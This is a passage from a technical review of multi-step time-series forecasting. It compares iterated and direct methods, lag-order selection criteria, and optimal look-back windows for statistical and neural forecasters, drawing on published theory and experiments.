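The one-step and direct predictors are the ordinary iterated and direct least-squares forecasts, respectively. The intermediate predictor also iterates a one-step model, but its coefficients minimise the squared errors of all $H$ steps together. It has as few coefficients as the one-step predictor and the same objective as the direct one.

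If the forecaster observes the whole state, all three predictors are correctly specified and differ only in estimation error. Somalwar and colleagues derive the limit of the sample size times this error, and prove that the limit is smallest for the one-step predictor and largest for the direct one. One-step least squares attains the Cramér–Rao bound, the lowest variance a well-behaved estimator can have in large samples. The multi-step objective is less precise because the errors it sums contain shocks accumulated over several periods. Direct fitting is the least precise because it also does not use the relationship between the weights at different horizons.

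They checked the formulas on forecasts five steps ahead in a two-component system. The first component has a coefficient of 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9 and also depends on the second, whose coefficient is 0.75. They averaged the results over 2,500 simulated datasets, at sample sizes up to 3,000. The errors converged to the predicted values, and the ranking held in all three cases.

Part of the direct predictor's disadvantage in this design is avoidable. With two observed components and one input, the one-step model has 6 coefficients and the direct model has 70. For simplicity, Somalwar and colleagues keep the direct model's weights on inputs that arrive too late to affect the outcome. Without those weights, the direct model would have 50 coefficients.

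For a single series without inputs, they find that the difference between the methods disappears as the coefficient approaches one. The formulas for a first-order autoregression give the direct forecast an estimation error at five steps that is 33% larger than the iterated forecast's when the coefficient is 0.9, and 2% larger when it is 0.99. The difference remains in the two-component system because the second coefficient stays at 0.75.

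The ranking reverses when the forecaster sees only part of the state. Somalwar and colleagues let the forecaster observe only the first component of the state, with measurement error, and removed the inputs, so all three predictors are misspecified. With unlimited data, the direct predictor has the smallest error and the one-step predictor has the largest.

The ranking follows because the direct predictor minimises the multi-step error over all possible weights, while the intermediate predictor minimises it only over weights that some one-step model could generate by iteration. The one-step predictor's weights are also of this kind, but they minimise a different error. Simulations with the same horizon, coefficients and number of datasets confirmed the ranking.

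In their extreme example, discussed earlier, the one-step coefficient converges to 0.99 although both hidden components have a coefficient of 0.9. The second component pushes the first in the same direction for many periods, so the observed series moves smoothly. The series has a variance of about 270, but its change from one period to the next has a variance of only about 6. A coefficient near one is therefore best for forecasting one step ahead but far too high for forecasting twenty steps ahead.

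The intermediate predictor nearly solves this problem. Its single coefficient converges to about 0.96 if it minimises the summed error over twenty steps. At the twentieth step, the predictor's mean squared error is 87% of the variance of the series, compared with 86% for the direct forecast and 105% for the one-step fit. Most of the one-step fit's extra error in this example comes from minimising the one-step error, and very little comes from using a single coefficient.

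Somalwar and colleagues also used the predictors to control the system, planning twenty steps ahead. In the partly observed system with a first coefficient of 0.75, only the direct predictor led to a stable controller. In a fully observed system, the intermediate predictor had less estimation error than the direct one, but its control cost approached the optimum more slowly as the sample grew.

### Why linear models can still have an approximation gap

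The reversed ranking need not contradict the claim by Green and colleagues that iterated and direct linear forecasts have the same approximation error. That claim concerns the best forecast each method could produce, while Somalwar and colleagues compare the forecasts to which the fitted models converge.

The proof by Green and colleagues covers two lags and two steps. To reproduce direct weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, the one-step coefficients must satisfy $b_1^2+b_2=\alpha_1$ and $b_1b_2=\alpha_2$. Eliminating $b_2$ leaves

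$$b_1^3-\alpha_1b_1+\alpha_2=0,$$

and a cubic equation with real coefficients always has a real solution.

The same idea works for other orders and horizons, with one exception. A one-step model with $p$ lags reproduces the direct weights at horizon $h$ exactly when $x^p-b_1x^{p-1}-\dots-b_p$ divides

$$x^{h+p-1}-\alpha_1x^{p-1}-\dots-\alpha_p .$$

Every real polynomial is a product of real factors of degree one or two, so a divisor of even degree $p$ always exists. A divisor of odd degree requires at least one real root, which the polynomial may not have when the horizon is even. For example, with one lag and two steps, the polynomial is $x^2-\alpha_1$, which has no real root if $\alpha_1$ is negative.

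The series $y_t=-0.5\,y_{t-2}+\varepsilon_t$ is an example. Its best two-step forecast is $-0.5\,y_t$, which a direct regression on one lag can reproduce. An iterated one-lag model can do no better than forecast zero, whatever criterion the forecaster uses to fit it. With unit innovation variance, the iterated model's approximation error is at least 1/3.

Even where suitable one-step coefficients exist, one-step least squares is not designed to find them, and they usually differ from horizon to horizon. In the signal example, matching the direct weight requires a one-step coefficient of 0.64 at two steps, 0.71 at three and 0.78 at five, but one-step least squares converges to 0.45.

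Simulations by Green and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. They fitted linear models with two lags to series with measurement error, using 10,000 observations for each model, so estimation error was small. Direct fitting tended to do better than iteration where measurement error was large relative to the shocks in the underlying process. It would have had little to gain if the approximation errors were equal in practice.

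McElroy reaches the same diagnosis by keeping the model fixed and changing only the criterion used to fit it. He calculates the limiting parameters under each criterion and the resulting mean squared error, leaving out estimation error. In his first set of calculations, the changes in the series follow an ARMA process with one autoregressive and one moving-average coefficient, while the fitted model has two coefficients of the same kind. Fitting the model to two-step errors barely improved its two-step forecasts and could make its one-step forecasts considerably worse.

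The gains were larger for monthly seasonal data. McElroy assumed the true process was the "airline model", a standard seasonal model that statistical agencies use, and fitted seven wrong models to it. Fitting to twelve-step errors improved the twelve-month forecasts, though not dramatically for most models. For two, he puts the improvement at roughly 15–25% of the mean squared error. These figures are reductions in approximation error alone, so the net gain in a finite sample would be smaller.

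### Misspecification that shrinks with the sample

*Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs* points out that if the misspecification is fixed, however small, direct fitting must forecast better than iteration once the sample is large enough. This result is of little use to a forecaster with a few hundred observations, for whom approximation error and estimation error may be about equally large.

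Schorfheide (2005), in *VAR forecasting under misspecification*, keeps both errors in play by letting the misspecification shrink as the sample grows. In the notation of a poster by Gonzalez Casasus (2026), with $n$ for the sample size, the series follows

$$y_t=F_1y_{t-1}+\dots+F_{p_*}y_{t-p_*}+\varepsilon_t+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}A_j\,\varepsilon_{t-j}.$$

The last term is the part that an autoregression of order $p_*$ cannot capture. It is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, and approximation error depends on its square, so approximation error shrinks like $1/n$, as estimation error does. Their ratio stays the same as the sample grows, and the better method depends on $\alpha$. Letting the term shrink with $n$ is a way to approximate finite samples in which neither error is negligible, not a claim that a real series changes when the forecaster collects more data.

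A one-lag model shows how the trade-off works. Suppose

$$y_t=\phi\,y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n}\,\varepsilon_{t-1}.$$

To first order in $1/n$, direct fitting saves an approximation error of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\alpha^2(1-\phi^2)(h-1)^2\phi^{2(h-1)},$$

while its estimation penalty is the same as in a correct model. At two steps the penalty is $(1-\phi^2)\sigma^2/n$, so direct fitting wins if $\alpha^2\phi^2>1$. With $\phi=0.9$, the break-even values are:

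| Horizon | Break-even $\alpha$ | Moving-average coefficient, $n=100$ | Moving-average coefficient, $n=400$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 0.56 | 0.28 |

The approximation holds only when the moving-average coefficient is small, so the twenty-step values are rough. Still, misspecification clearly must be much stronger at twenty steps than at two for direct forecasts to be more accurate than iterated ones. This matches Schorfheide's general conclusion that fitting to the multi-step error is preferable when misspecification is severe.

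A forecaster cannot reliably choose between the two methods by estimating $\alpha$, because more data do not make the estimate more precise. The moving-average coefficient is of order $1/\sqrt n$, and so is the sampling error of any estimate of it. Schorfheide proposes a criterion that chooses the number of lags and the forecasting method together. In large samples it gives an unbiased estimate of each candidate's forecast error, but the estimate never becomes exact. In simulations in *Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection*, forecasts chosen by an extended version of the criterion were nearly as accurate as those from the better of the two methods.

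### Evidence from US monthly series

Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006) made the largest classic comparison in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*. They forecast 170 US monthly macroeconomic series 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead, using data from 1959 to 2002. Most of the forecasts begin in 1979. Each forecast used only data available at the time, so the estimation samples for most series grew from about 230 months to about 500. They differenced series with unit roots before fitting the models.

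They used models with 4 lags, with 12 lags, and with a number of lags chosen by one of two statistical criteria. The results differed sharply between the 35 series for prices, wages and money and the other 135. The table gives the mean ratio of the direct forecast's mean squared error to the iterated forecast's, so a value below one favours direct fitting:

| Series | Lags | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
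|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, wages and money | 4 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Prices, wages and money | 12 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| All others | 4 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| All others | 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

For prices, wages and money, a four-lag model leaves a large approximation error. At a twelve-month horizon, fitting the four-lag model directly gave a mean squared error 13% lower than iterating it. Iterating a twelve-lag model lowered the error by 20%, and fitting the twelve-lag model directly lowered it by 21%, so direct fitting helped little once the model had twelve lags. Since extra lags normally increase estimation error, approximation error probably made up at least a fifth of the four-lag iterated forecast's mean squared error.

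Marcellino and colleagues attribute this to moving-average terms. They fitted ARMA-type models to the changes in the eight price and wage series that gained most from direct fitting, and found moving-average coefficients between 0.50 and 0.94. With a coefficient of 0.93, the weights in the best forecast shrink by only 7% per lag, so a model with four lags omits many earlier values that still carry substantial weight.

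For the other series, four lags seem to be enough. Going from four to twelve lags made the iterated forecasts 3% worse at twelve months and 5% worse at twenty-four, so the extra lags increased estimation error more than they reduced approximation error. At twenty-four months, direct forecasts with four lags were 9% worse than iterated ones, so the added estimation error again outweighed any reduction in approximation error.

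That loss is larger than estimation error in a correct, stable model would explain. Marcellino and colleagues simulated 200 datasets in which the iterated model was correct. For these 135 series, the mean ratio was below the observed 1.09 in more than 99.5% of the simulated datasets. Part of the reason may be that the real economy's coefficients changed, while the simulations kept them constant.

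Two further results agree with the split into approximation and estimation error. Direct forecasts improved slightly relative to iterated ones in the second half of the forecast period, when the estimation samples were longer. They did worse relative to iterated ones as the number of coefficients rose. Marcellino and colleagues also fitted two-series models to 2,000 randomly drawn pairs, and with twelve lags the mean ratio at twenty-four months was 1.16, compared with 1.10 for single series. Averaged over all the single series, the most accurate forecasts came from iterating a model whose lag length was chosen by the Akaike information criterion, which often selects many lags.

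Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann used the same 170 series in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*. In their theory and simulations, iterated forecasts do better in small samples and at long horizons, while direct forecasts may do better when the model's dynamics are wrong. Adding a few factors that summarise the movements of many series improved the forecasts of many variables, particularly at short horizons. Some of the approximation error therefore came from ignoring other series, and changing the fitting method could not remove it.

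*An empirical investigation of direct and iterated multistep conditional forecasts* extends the comparison to forecasts that take the future path of another variable as given. It uses models with two or three macroeconomic series. Its results over comparable samples reinforce those of Marcellino and colleagues.

McElroy's real-data example uses one series, monthly retail sales of women's clothing. When he put the same parameter estimates into the direct and iterated formulas, the forecasts were indistinguishable. But estimates from different fitting criteria could give quite different forecasts, and the multi-step criteria tended to produce more conservative forecasts. One series is not enough to establish whether approximation error or estimation error is usually larger.

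### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection* applies a related criterion to 200 vector autoregressions built from US quarterly series. The task is to estimate how variables respond to a shock, which, like forecasting, can be done with iterated or direct methods. When the criterion also chose the number of lags and the strength of shrinkage, it selected direct estimates in 60% to 85% of the samples, depending on the horizon.

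This result is hard to compare with the one for monthly forecasts, although it looks like the opposite. A response to a shock depends only on the coefficients of the first lag, while a forecast depends on the coefficients of all lags. The percentages also show only how often the criterion estimated a lower error for the direct method, not how much lower it was. The paper concludes that neither method is clearly better and that the choice depends on the sample and the horizon.

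Łapiński and Ziółkowski (2025) report a much larger gain in *Ensembled Direct Multi-Step forecasting methodology with comparison on macroeconomic and financial data*. Their mean absolute percentage error improved on that of iterated forecasts by an average of 33.32%, for datasets that include consumer prices, GDP, interest rates and stock indices. Each forecast is a weighted average of several models, from linear regression to a neural network.

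However, they use the term "direct forecasting" for a different procedure. They forecast the first year or month, add that forecast to the training data as if it were an observation, refit the models and continue. They refit again after five years or months. No model is trained to predict a value several steps ahead from current data.

This procedure would not change a single least-squares model, because the added point lies on the fitted line and has no residual, so the old coefficients still minimise the sum of squares. Their method adds the average forecast of several models, and refitting pulls each model towards that average. It also recalculates the models' weights at each stage. The improvement may come from these features, so it cannot be used to measure the approximation error of iterated forecasts.

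*Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) provides indirect evidence about approximation error in financial data. It compares different models' forecasts of the volatility of 50 stocks, currencies and futures 1, 5 and 22 days ahead, but does not compare iterated with direct fitting. One benchmark is a regression on the logarithms of volatility over the past day, week and month, which approximates long memory with only three slopes and a constant.

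Only one of nine large pretrained models had a lower average loss than this regression at every horizon, and its advantage at one day was 1.6%. After Brini adjusted the average level of every model's variance forecasts, that advantage disappeared at one and five days. His loss function penalises forecasts that are too low more than those that are too high, so the split of mean squared error does not apply exactly. Still, if the small regression had a large approximation error, at least some of the more flexible models should have beaten it by more.

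## Choosing how many past values to use

In one-step forecasts, each extra lag adds about $\sigma^2/n$ of estimation error, so it is worth including only if it reduces the approximation error by more than that. For many series, this reduction shrinks steadily from one lag to the next. The best order is then the largest one at which the reduction still exceeds $\sigma^2/n$. A larger sample makes $\sigma^2/n$ smaller and so raises the best order.

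### How the best order grows with the sample

In the example of a signal observed with measurement error, the noise is 0.718 and each lag costs about $0.718/n$. Adding this cost to the approximation error gives the total error in excess of the noise:

| Order | Approximation error | Excess error, $n=100$ | Excess error, $n=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0796 | 0.0867 | 0.0803 |
| 2 | 0.0281 | 0.0425 | 0.0296 |
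| 3 | 0.0106 | 0.0322 | 0.0128 |
| 4 | 0.0041 | 0.0328 | 0.0070 |
| 5 | 0.0016 | 0.0375 | 0.0052 |
| 6 | 0.0006 | 0.0437 | 0.0049 |
| 7 | 0.0002 | 0.0505 | 0.0053 |

With 100 observations, the best order is 3. A fourth lag would reduce the approximation error by 0.0065 but add 0.0072 of estimation error. With 1,000 observations, each lag adds a tenth as much estimation error, and the best order is 6. Including one lag too many makes little difference, but leaving out lags can increase the error substantially. With 100 observations, a model two lags too short has an excess error of 0.087, compared with 0.038 for a model two lags too long.

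Each further lag reduces the approximation error by only about 39% as much as the previous lag, so it needs about 2.5 times as large a sample as the previous lag to be worthwhile. The fourth lag becomes worthwhile at about 110 observations, the fifth at 290, the sixth at 730 and the seventh at 1,900. The best number of lags therefore grows with the logarithm of the sample size, by two or three for every tenfold increase.

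For a long-memory series the approximation error falls only like $\sigma^2d^2/p$, where $d$ is the memory parameter. The excess error is then about

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{d^2}{p}+\frac pn\right),$$

which is smallest at $p=d\sqrt n$. The table compares fractional noise with $d=0.4$ with the signal example:

| Observations | Best order, signal example | Excess, share of noise | Best order, long memory | Excess, share of noise |
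|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 4.5% | 4 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 6 | 0.7% | 13 | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 8 | 0.09% | 40 | 0.8% |
| 100,000 | 11 | 0.01% | 126 | 0.25% |

The long-memory figures are rougher, because an order proportional to $\sqrt n$ is at the edge of the range in which Ing and Wei proved the rule for estimation error. At the best order, adding one more lag reduces approximation error by as much as it increases estimation error, but the two errors need not be equal. They are equal for the long-memory series, whereas in the signal example with 10,000 observations, estimation error makes up 86% of the excess.

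### Shibata's criterion

A forecaster does not know the approximation errors and has to judge each order from the data. The mean squared residual $\hat\sigma_k^2$ of a model with $k$ lags is a poor guide, because it falls even when the extra lag is useless. Shibata (1980), in *Asymptotically Efficient Selection of the Order of the Model for Estimating Parameters*, proposed choosing the order that minimises

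$$S_n(k)=(n+2k)\,\hat\sigma_k^2 .$$

If $a_k$ is the approximation error, the mean squared residual averages about $(\sigma^2+a_k)(1-k/n)$. Multiplying by $1+2k/n$ then gives approximately

$$\frac{S_n(k)}{n}\approx\sigma^2+a_k+\frac{k\,\sigma^2}{n},$$

which is the sum of noise, approximation error and estimation error. The factor combines the same two corrections as Akaike's final prediction error.

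Shibata derived a lower bound on the mean squared forecast error that any order chosen from the data can achieve in large samples. The order that minimises $S_n(k)$ attains this bound, a property called asymptotic efficiency. The proof requires normal shocks and, more importantly, a series that needs infinitely many lags. *Asymptotic efficiency of the order selection of a nongaussian AR process* (1997) extends the result to other shock distributions. Ing and Wei later proved the result for forecasts of the same series used to fit the model.

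Akaike's final prediction error and his later information criterion, AIC, do nearly the same thing. AIC is

$$\text{AIC}(k)=n\ln\hat\sigma_k^2+2k ,$$

and minimising it is equivalent to minimising $\hat\sigma_k^2e^{2k/n}$. With ten lags and 100 observations, Shibata's criterion multiplies the mean squared residual by 1.200, AIC by 1.221 and the final prediction error by 1.222. The three can disagree noticeably only if the number of lags is a sizeable fraction of the sample.

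### What AIC and BIC aim at

The Bayesian information criterion, BIC, charges more for each coefficient:

$$\text{BIC}(k)=n\ln\hat\sigma_k^2+k\ln n .$$

AIC estimates how well the fitted model will predict new data. Shibata's *Statistical Aspects of Model Selection* sets out its derivation, which uses the Kullback–Leibler information number, a measure of the distance between the model's probability distribution and the true one. BIC is instead meant to find the true order, assuming there is one.

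Suppose the true order is finite and the forecaster considers adding one unnecessary lag. In a large sample, the extra lag reduces $n\ln\hat\sigma_k^2$ by a random amount that has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. This reduction exceeds AIC's penalty of 2 about 16% of the time, however large the sample, so AIC keeps selecting models with too many lags. It exceeds BIC's penalty of $\ln n$ about 3% of the time with 100 observations and 0.9% with 1,000. BIC is therefore consistent, meaning that its probability of selecting the true order tends to one as the sample grows.

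BIC's tendency to choose fewer lags makes forecasts worse when the true process has no finite order. In the signal example, the expected value of BIC is lowest at about two lags with 100 observations, four with 1,000 and six with 10,000. The excess errors at these orders are 32%, 42% and 58% above the lowest possible.

Even if a finite true order exists, a model of that order need not give the best forecasts. Consider a second-order autoregression whose partial autocorrelation at lag two is 0.1. With $n$ observations, including the second lag reduces the one-step mean squared error by about 1% of the noise variance, but estimating its coefficient adds $1/n$ of the noise variance. The second lag therefore improves the forecast only when there are more than about 100 observations. With 50 observations, the excess error is about 3% of the noise variance for the one-lag model and about 4% for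 the correct two-lag model. The expected value of BIC favours the second lag only from about 520 observations, so between 100 and 520 BIC tends to leave out a lag that would improve the forecast.

### A separate order for each horizon

In the signal example, the amount by which any given lag reduces a direct forecast's approximation error is multiplied by 0.81 with each additional step in the horizon. The noise also rises with the horizon, so each lag adds more estimation error. With 1,000 observations, the best order for a direct forecast falls from 6 at one step to about 5 at five steps and 3 or 4 at ten.

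Bhansali proved that a forecaster can choose the number of past values from the data by applying Shibata's criterion to the residuals of each $h$-step regression. For direct forecasts of a series with infinite order, this choice is asymptotically efficient at each horizon. He also derived an error bound for iterated forecasts and used it to compare them with direct forecasts.

Bhansali's result does not settle whether to use a direct forecast. The better method can depend on the unknown coefficients, even when the true order is known, so *Selecting optimal multistep predictors for autoregressive processes of unknown order* uses past forecast errors to choose the order and the method together.

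The forecaster goes back to the earliest date with enough data to fit every model, fits the models to the data up to that date, forecasts $h$ steps ahead and records the squared errors. Repeating this at each later date and adding up the squared errors gives every model's accumulated prediction error. Rissanen had proposed the one-step version in 1986 for finding the true order. Ing's procedure has three steps:

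1. Select the order with the smallest accumulated one-step error.
2. Find the order with the smallest accumulated $h$-step error for direct forecasts, and do the same for iterated forecasts, considering for these only orders at least as large as the one from step 1.
3. Compare the two winners and use the one with the smaller accumulated error.

Ing proved that if the true order is finite and among those considered, this procedure eventually settles on the best combination with probability one. The restriction in step 2 excludes short iterated models even if they would forecast well, because Ing defines the best forecast so that the loss from too short a model is infinite.

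The accumulated errors also include forecasts from times when the forecaster had much less data. A model whose estimation error is $c/i$ after $i$ observations accumulates about

$$c\left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n\right)\approx c\ln n ,$$

while an approximation error of $a$ accumulates to $na$. Per forecast, the criterion therefore compares $a+c\ln n/n$ across models, although the next forecast will have an excess error of only $a+c/n$. Like BIC, it finds the true order in the long run but tends to select models that are too short when small coefficients matter.

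### Criteria for misspecified models

AIC and BIC charge for the number of coefficients, but two misspecified models with equally many coefficients can have different estimation errors. According to Díaz Rubio, Giannerini and Goracci (2022), in *A multivariate extension of the Misspecification-Resistant Information Criterion*, Hsu, Ing and Tong addressed this in 2019 by estimating the two parts of the forecast error separately. For a direct regression with inputs $x_t$ and limiting $h$-step errors $u_t$, they write the mean squared forecast error as

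$$\text{MI}_h+\frac{\text{VI}_h}{n}.$$

The misspecification index $\text{MI}_h$ is the variance of $u_t$, so it contains both noise and approximation error. The variability index $\text{VI}_h$ gives the estimation error:

$$\text{VI}_h=\operatorname{tr}(R^{-1}C_0)+2\sum_{s=1}^{h-1}\operatorname{tr}(R^{-1}C_s),\qquad C_s=E\big[x_1x_{1+s}^\top u_1u_{1+s}\big],$$

where $R$ is the average of $x_tx_t^\top$. The criterion replaces both indices with estimates from the residuals and selects the model with the smallest

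$$\widehat{\text{MI}}_h+\frac{\alpha_n}{n}\,\widehat{\text{VI}}_h .$$

The weight $\alpha_n$ must grow faster than $\sqrt n$ but more slowly than $n$. If two models have the same misspecification index, random error will make their estimated indices differ by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$. The second term must be larger than this difference for the model with less estimation error to be chosen. It must also shrink to zero as $n$ grows, so that real differences in misspecification determine the choice in large samples.

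Such a heavy weight works better for a short, fixed list of models than for a long sequence of lags. With $\alpha_n=n^{0.6}$ and 1,000 observations, the criterion multiplies the estimation error by 63. In the signal example, it would select two lags, whose excess error of 0.030 is six times that of the best order. Díaz Rubio and colleagues note that the criterion can also be efficient when the number of variables grows with the sample, but this is a large-sample property.

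Their own extension covers several series that depend on a single predictor. The two indices become matrices, and the criterion uses the largest eigenvalue of each. For the misspecification index, this eigenvalue is the error variance of the least predictable combination of the series. In their example, two series follow a second-order autoregression. One candidate model omits a lagged predictor, and the other uses only an uninformative one. The new criterion selects the better model, but AIC and BIC do not. Because each model has only one predictor, the extension can help a forecaster choose which past value to use, but not how many.

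### A theory of the look-back window

For a neural network, the look-back window takes the place of the order. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) argued in *Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting* that each model has a best window, which depends on the amount of training data. Many researchers have treated a longer window as an improvement, or at least as a test of a good model.

They describe a window by its intrinsic dimension $d$, the number of values needed to summarise it, which grows roughly in proportion to its length. They assume that the variances along these dimensions fall like $i^{-\alpha}$, so that longer windows add less and less information. The network is approximated by a model that divides the space of possible windows into $N$ regions and fits a linear forecast in each. If there are $D$ training examples and the network is large, the part of the error that matters for choosing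 the window is approximately

$$A\,d^{-(\alpha-1)}+B\,\frac{Nd}{D}.$$

The constants $A$ and $B$ depend on the series and the forecast length. The second term follows the usual rule for estimation error, since $N$ linear forecasts with $d$ inputs each have $Nd$ coefficients in total. The sum is smallest when $d$ is proportional to $(D/N)^{1/\alpha}$, so the best window lengthens with more data and shortens with a larger network. With $\alpha=2$, the best window grows as the square root of the amount of data, as the best order does for a long-memory autoregression. In the experiments, $\alpha$ was always below 2, which implies that the best window grows faster than the square root.

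If the network is small relative to the dataset, the theory predicts that the best window hardly depends on the amount of data. If data are so scarce that the network in effect looks up the most similar training example, the predicted best dimension grows like $\ln D/\ln\ln D$, which rises by only about 27% when the dataset grows from 10,000 to a million examples.

Shi and colleagues divide the error into a "Bayesian" loss and an "approximation" loss, which differ from the usual statistical noise and approximation error. Their Bayesian loss is the error of the best forecast from the window, so it includes the error from using a short window. Their approximation loss includes the error from learning on a finite sample. For a three-lag autoregression fitted to 100 observations of the signal example, the Bayesian loss is 0.729, of which 0.011 is approximation error in the usual sense. The approximation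 loss is 0.022, all of it estimation error.

The theory was tested on forecasts of the next 192 values of standard datasets, with linear models, multilayer perceptrons, a convolutional network and a transformer. Each amount of training data had a best window, or number of past values to use, and this window lengthened as the data increased. The best window depended even more on the series. With a linear model, it was under 30 values for daily exchange rates, even with all the training data, but over 300 for hourly readings from an electricity transformer with only 11% of the data. Exchange rates behave much like random walks, so nearly all the useful information is in the latest value.

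Once extra width no longer improved the forecasts, making the convolutional network wider shortened the input window that worked best, as the theory predicts. Reducing the detail of the input had a similar effect to shortening it. Compressing windows of 336 values into fewer points improved forecasts on a weather dataset but could make them worse on a larger traffic dataset, where the network had enough data to use the detail.

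These results support the direction of the theory more than its exact formulas. Several terms in the derivation are upper bounds that Shi and colleagues treat as approximate equalities, and their datasets are small. Their advice to compare models fairly by giving each its own best window does not depend on the formulas, because it requires only that the best window differs between models.

### Is there always a single best window?

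In *Optimal Look-back Horizon for Time Series Forecasting in Federated Learning*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to federated learning, in which many organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. They model each series as a sum of seasonal cycles, an autoregression, a trend and random shocks. The Bayesian loss, which they call "irreducible", nevertheless falls as the window grows until it levels off, while the approximation loss rises. They conclude that the total has a single minimum, at the shortest window beyond which the Bayesian loss barely improves.

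The proof has a gap. For windows shorter than the proposed minimum, it adds a fall in the Bayesian loss to a possible rise in the approximation loss and concludes that the total must fall. That follows only if the rise is smaller than the fall. A seasonal series shows how the conclusion can fail:

$$y_t=0.5\,y_{t-12}+\varepsilon_t .$$

With unit innovation variance and 100 observations, forecasting the mean gives an excess error of 0.33. Each of the first eleven lags adds estimation error but no information, so the excess rises to about 0.48. The twelfth lag reduces it to 0.12, and further lags raise it again. A forecaster who adds lags one at a time and stops when the forecasts get worse would stop before reaching the best window, which is twelve lags.

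Tang and colleagues also give a formula for the best window. It is the longer of two lengths, the autoregression's memory and the longest seasonal cycle that matters. They measure memory by how slowly shocks fade. For a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.9 and a 95% threshold, the formula gives a window of 29 values, although the best forecast needs only the latest one. The formula also does not depend on the amount of data, which was central to the original theory. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may not hold for series with long memory or near-unit roots, and that it may overstate the effective sample size because training windows overlap.

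Experiments support the importance of covering a full seasonal cycle. In *When Does Retrieval Help Time-Series Forecasting?*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) trained six kinds of network on windows of different lengths. On one set of transformer readings with a strong daily cycle of 96 values, shortening the window from 96 values to 12 raised the average mean squared error from 0.332 to 0.834. Repeating the last full day reduced it to 0.427. On a similar dataset with a weak daily cycle, shortening the window raised the error only from 0.181 to 0.228.

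They also ran 1,656 simulations in which they varied the window length, cycle length and forecast horizon independently. Retrieving earlier parts of the series helped mainly when the window was too short to show where in the cycle the series was. The window length at which this benefit disappeared depended on the cycle length and hardly at all on the horizon.

Once a window covers the main cycle, more history can still help. *TA-SparseMG* (2026) reports that a network's mean squared error, averaged over six datasets, fell about 19%, from 0.354 to 0.287, as its window grew from 96 to 720 values.

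### The reported 68% loss with a 3,000-step window

Ahuja, Prateek and colleagues (*Retrieval Mechanisms Surpass Long-Context Scaling in Time Series Forecasting*, 2026) tested much longer windows and reported an "inverse scaling law". They trained PatchTST, a transformer model that reads a series in short overlapping patches, to forecast hourly readings from electrical transformers 96 hours ahead. When they lengthened the window from 720 values to 3,000, the model's mean squared error rose from 0.385 to 0.647, which they describe as a 68% loss of accuracy. The root mean squared error, which measures the typical size of an error, rose by about 30%.

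An ordinary transformer network did worse, with its error tripling from 0.441 to 1.323. PatchTST's error rose by 73% on a second set of readings from electrical transformers and by 277% on exchange rates. Ahuja and colleagues attribute these increases to irrelevant old values that spread the network's attention too thinly. As evidence, they report that the normalised entropy of the attention weights, which is 1 when the network weights all patches equally, rose from 0.952 with 336 past values to 0.989 with 3,000.

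This evidence is weak. The attention was already nearly uniform with the short window. The paper also reports that the effective number of patches, defined as the exponential of the entropy, fell to 0.1. By that definition it cannot be less than 1, and a normalized entropy of 0.989 over 375 patches implies about 350.

A simpler explanation is the size of the dataset. A network with unlimited data could learn to ignore old values, so the extra error must come from learning on a limited sample or from incomplete training. The main dataset has 14,400 hours, with 60% for training. That is enough for ten separate stretches of 720 inputs and 96 outcomes, but only two with 3,000 inputs. A longer input also makes the model larger, because PatchTST's final layer normally has separate weights for every patch. With their settings, that layer grows from about 1.1 million weights to 4.6 million.

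The main results come from at most 10 passes through the data. In a further experiment in the appendix, with up to 100 passes and a different learning-rate schedule, the error with 3,000 values was 0.426, only about 8% above the 0.395 with 720 values. Most of the 68% gap was therefore due to the training schedule. All the results use a single random seed, so it is hard to know how much of the remaining 8% is chance.

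Ahuja and colleagues recommend keeping the window at 720 values and retrieving similar stretches from the rest of the history. This gave an error of 0.379, slightly below PatchTST's 0.385 with the same window. The advantage was larger at longer horizons, with an error of 0.438 at 336 hours compared with PatchTST's 0.503.

### Long windows in pretrained forecasters

A pretrained forecaster learns its weights from many other series before forecasting a new one. Lengthening its window adds no coefficients to estimate from the new series, so the usual argument against long windows does not apply directly.

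*Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?* (Butera, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) proves that when one model forecasts many series, each depending on its last $P$ values but with different coefficients, the lowest possible error generally requires a window longer than $P$. The model has to infer from the window which kind of process generated the series, so the window serves partly as a sample for estimating the coefficients. For linear autoregressions, the rule for estimation error suggests that a long window of $W$ values gives an excess error of about $P\sigma^2/W$, which keeps falling as $W$ grows.

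They simulated 1,000 nonlinear series that each depended on two past values. Networks that were each trained on a single series came close to the lowest possible error with a window of two values. A network shared by all the series needed a much longer window. In a second experiment, they gave two pretrained models the latest 24 values of real series and a separate stretch of values that ended two weeks earlier. On most of the four datasets, lengthening the older stretch improved the forecasts about as much as lengthening an ordinary window. The older values therefore helped mainly to identify the process, not because the next day depended on them directly.

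As expected, pretrained models benefited more from longer windows than a network trained from scratch in direct comparisons. In *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026) forecast vehicle counts at a road junction from a series of 7,478 seconds. As the window grew from 180 to 2,460 values, the percentage error of a small PatchTST trained from scratch rose from 31.5% to 52%. The error of TimesFM, a pretrained model, fell from 36% to 21% at 1,260 values and then rose slightly to 22.5%. For hourly electricity demand in Poland, the error of another pretrained model, Chronos-2, fell from 6.7% with 120 values to 4.4% with 624.

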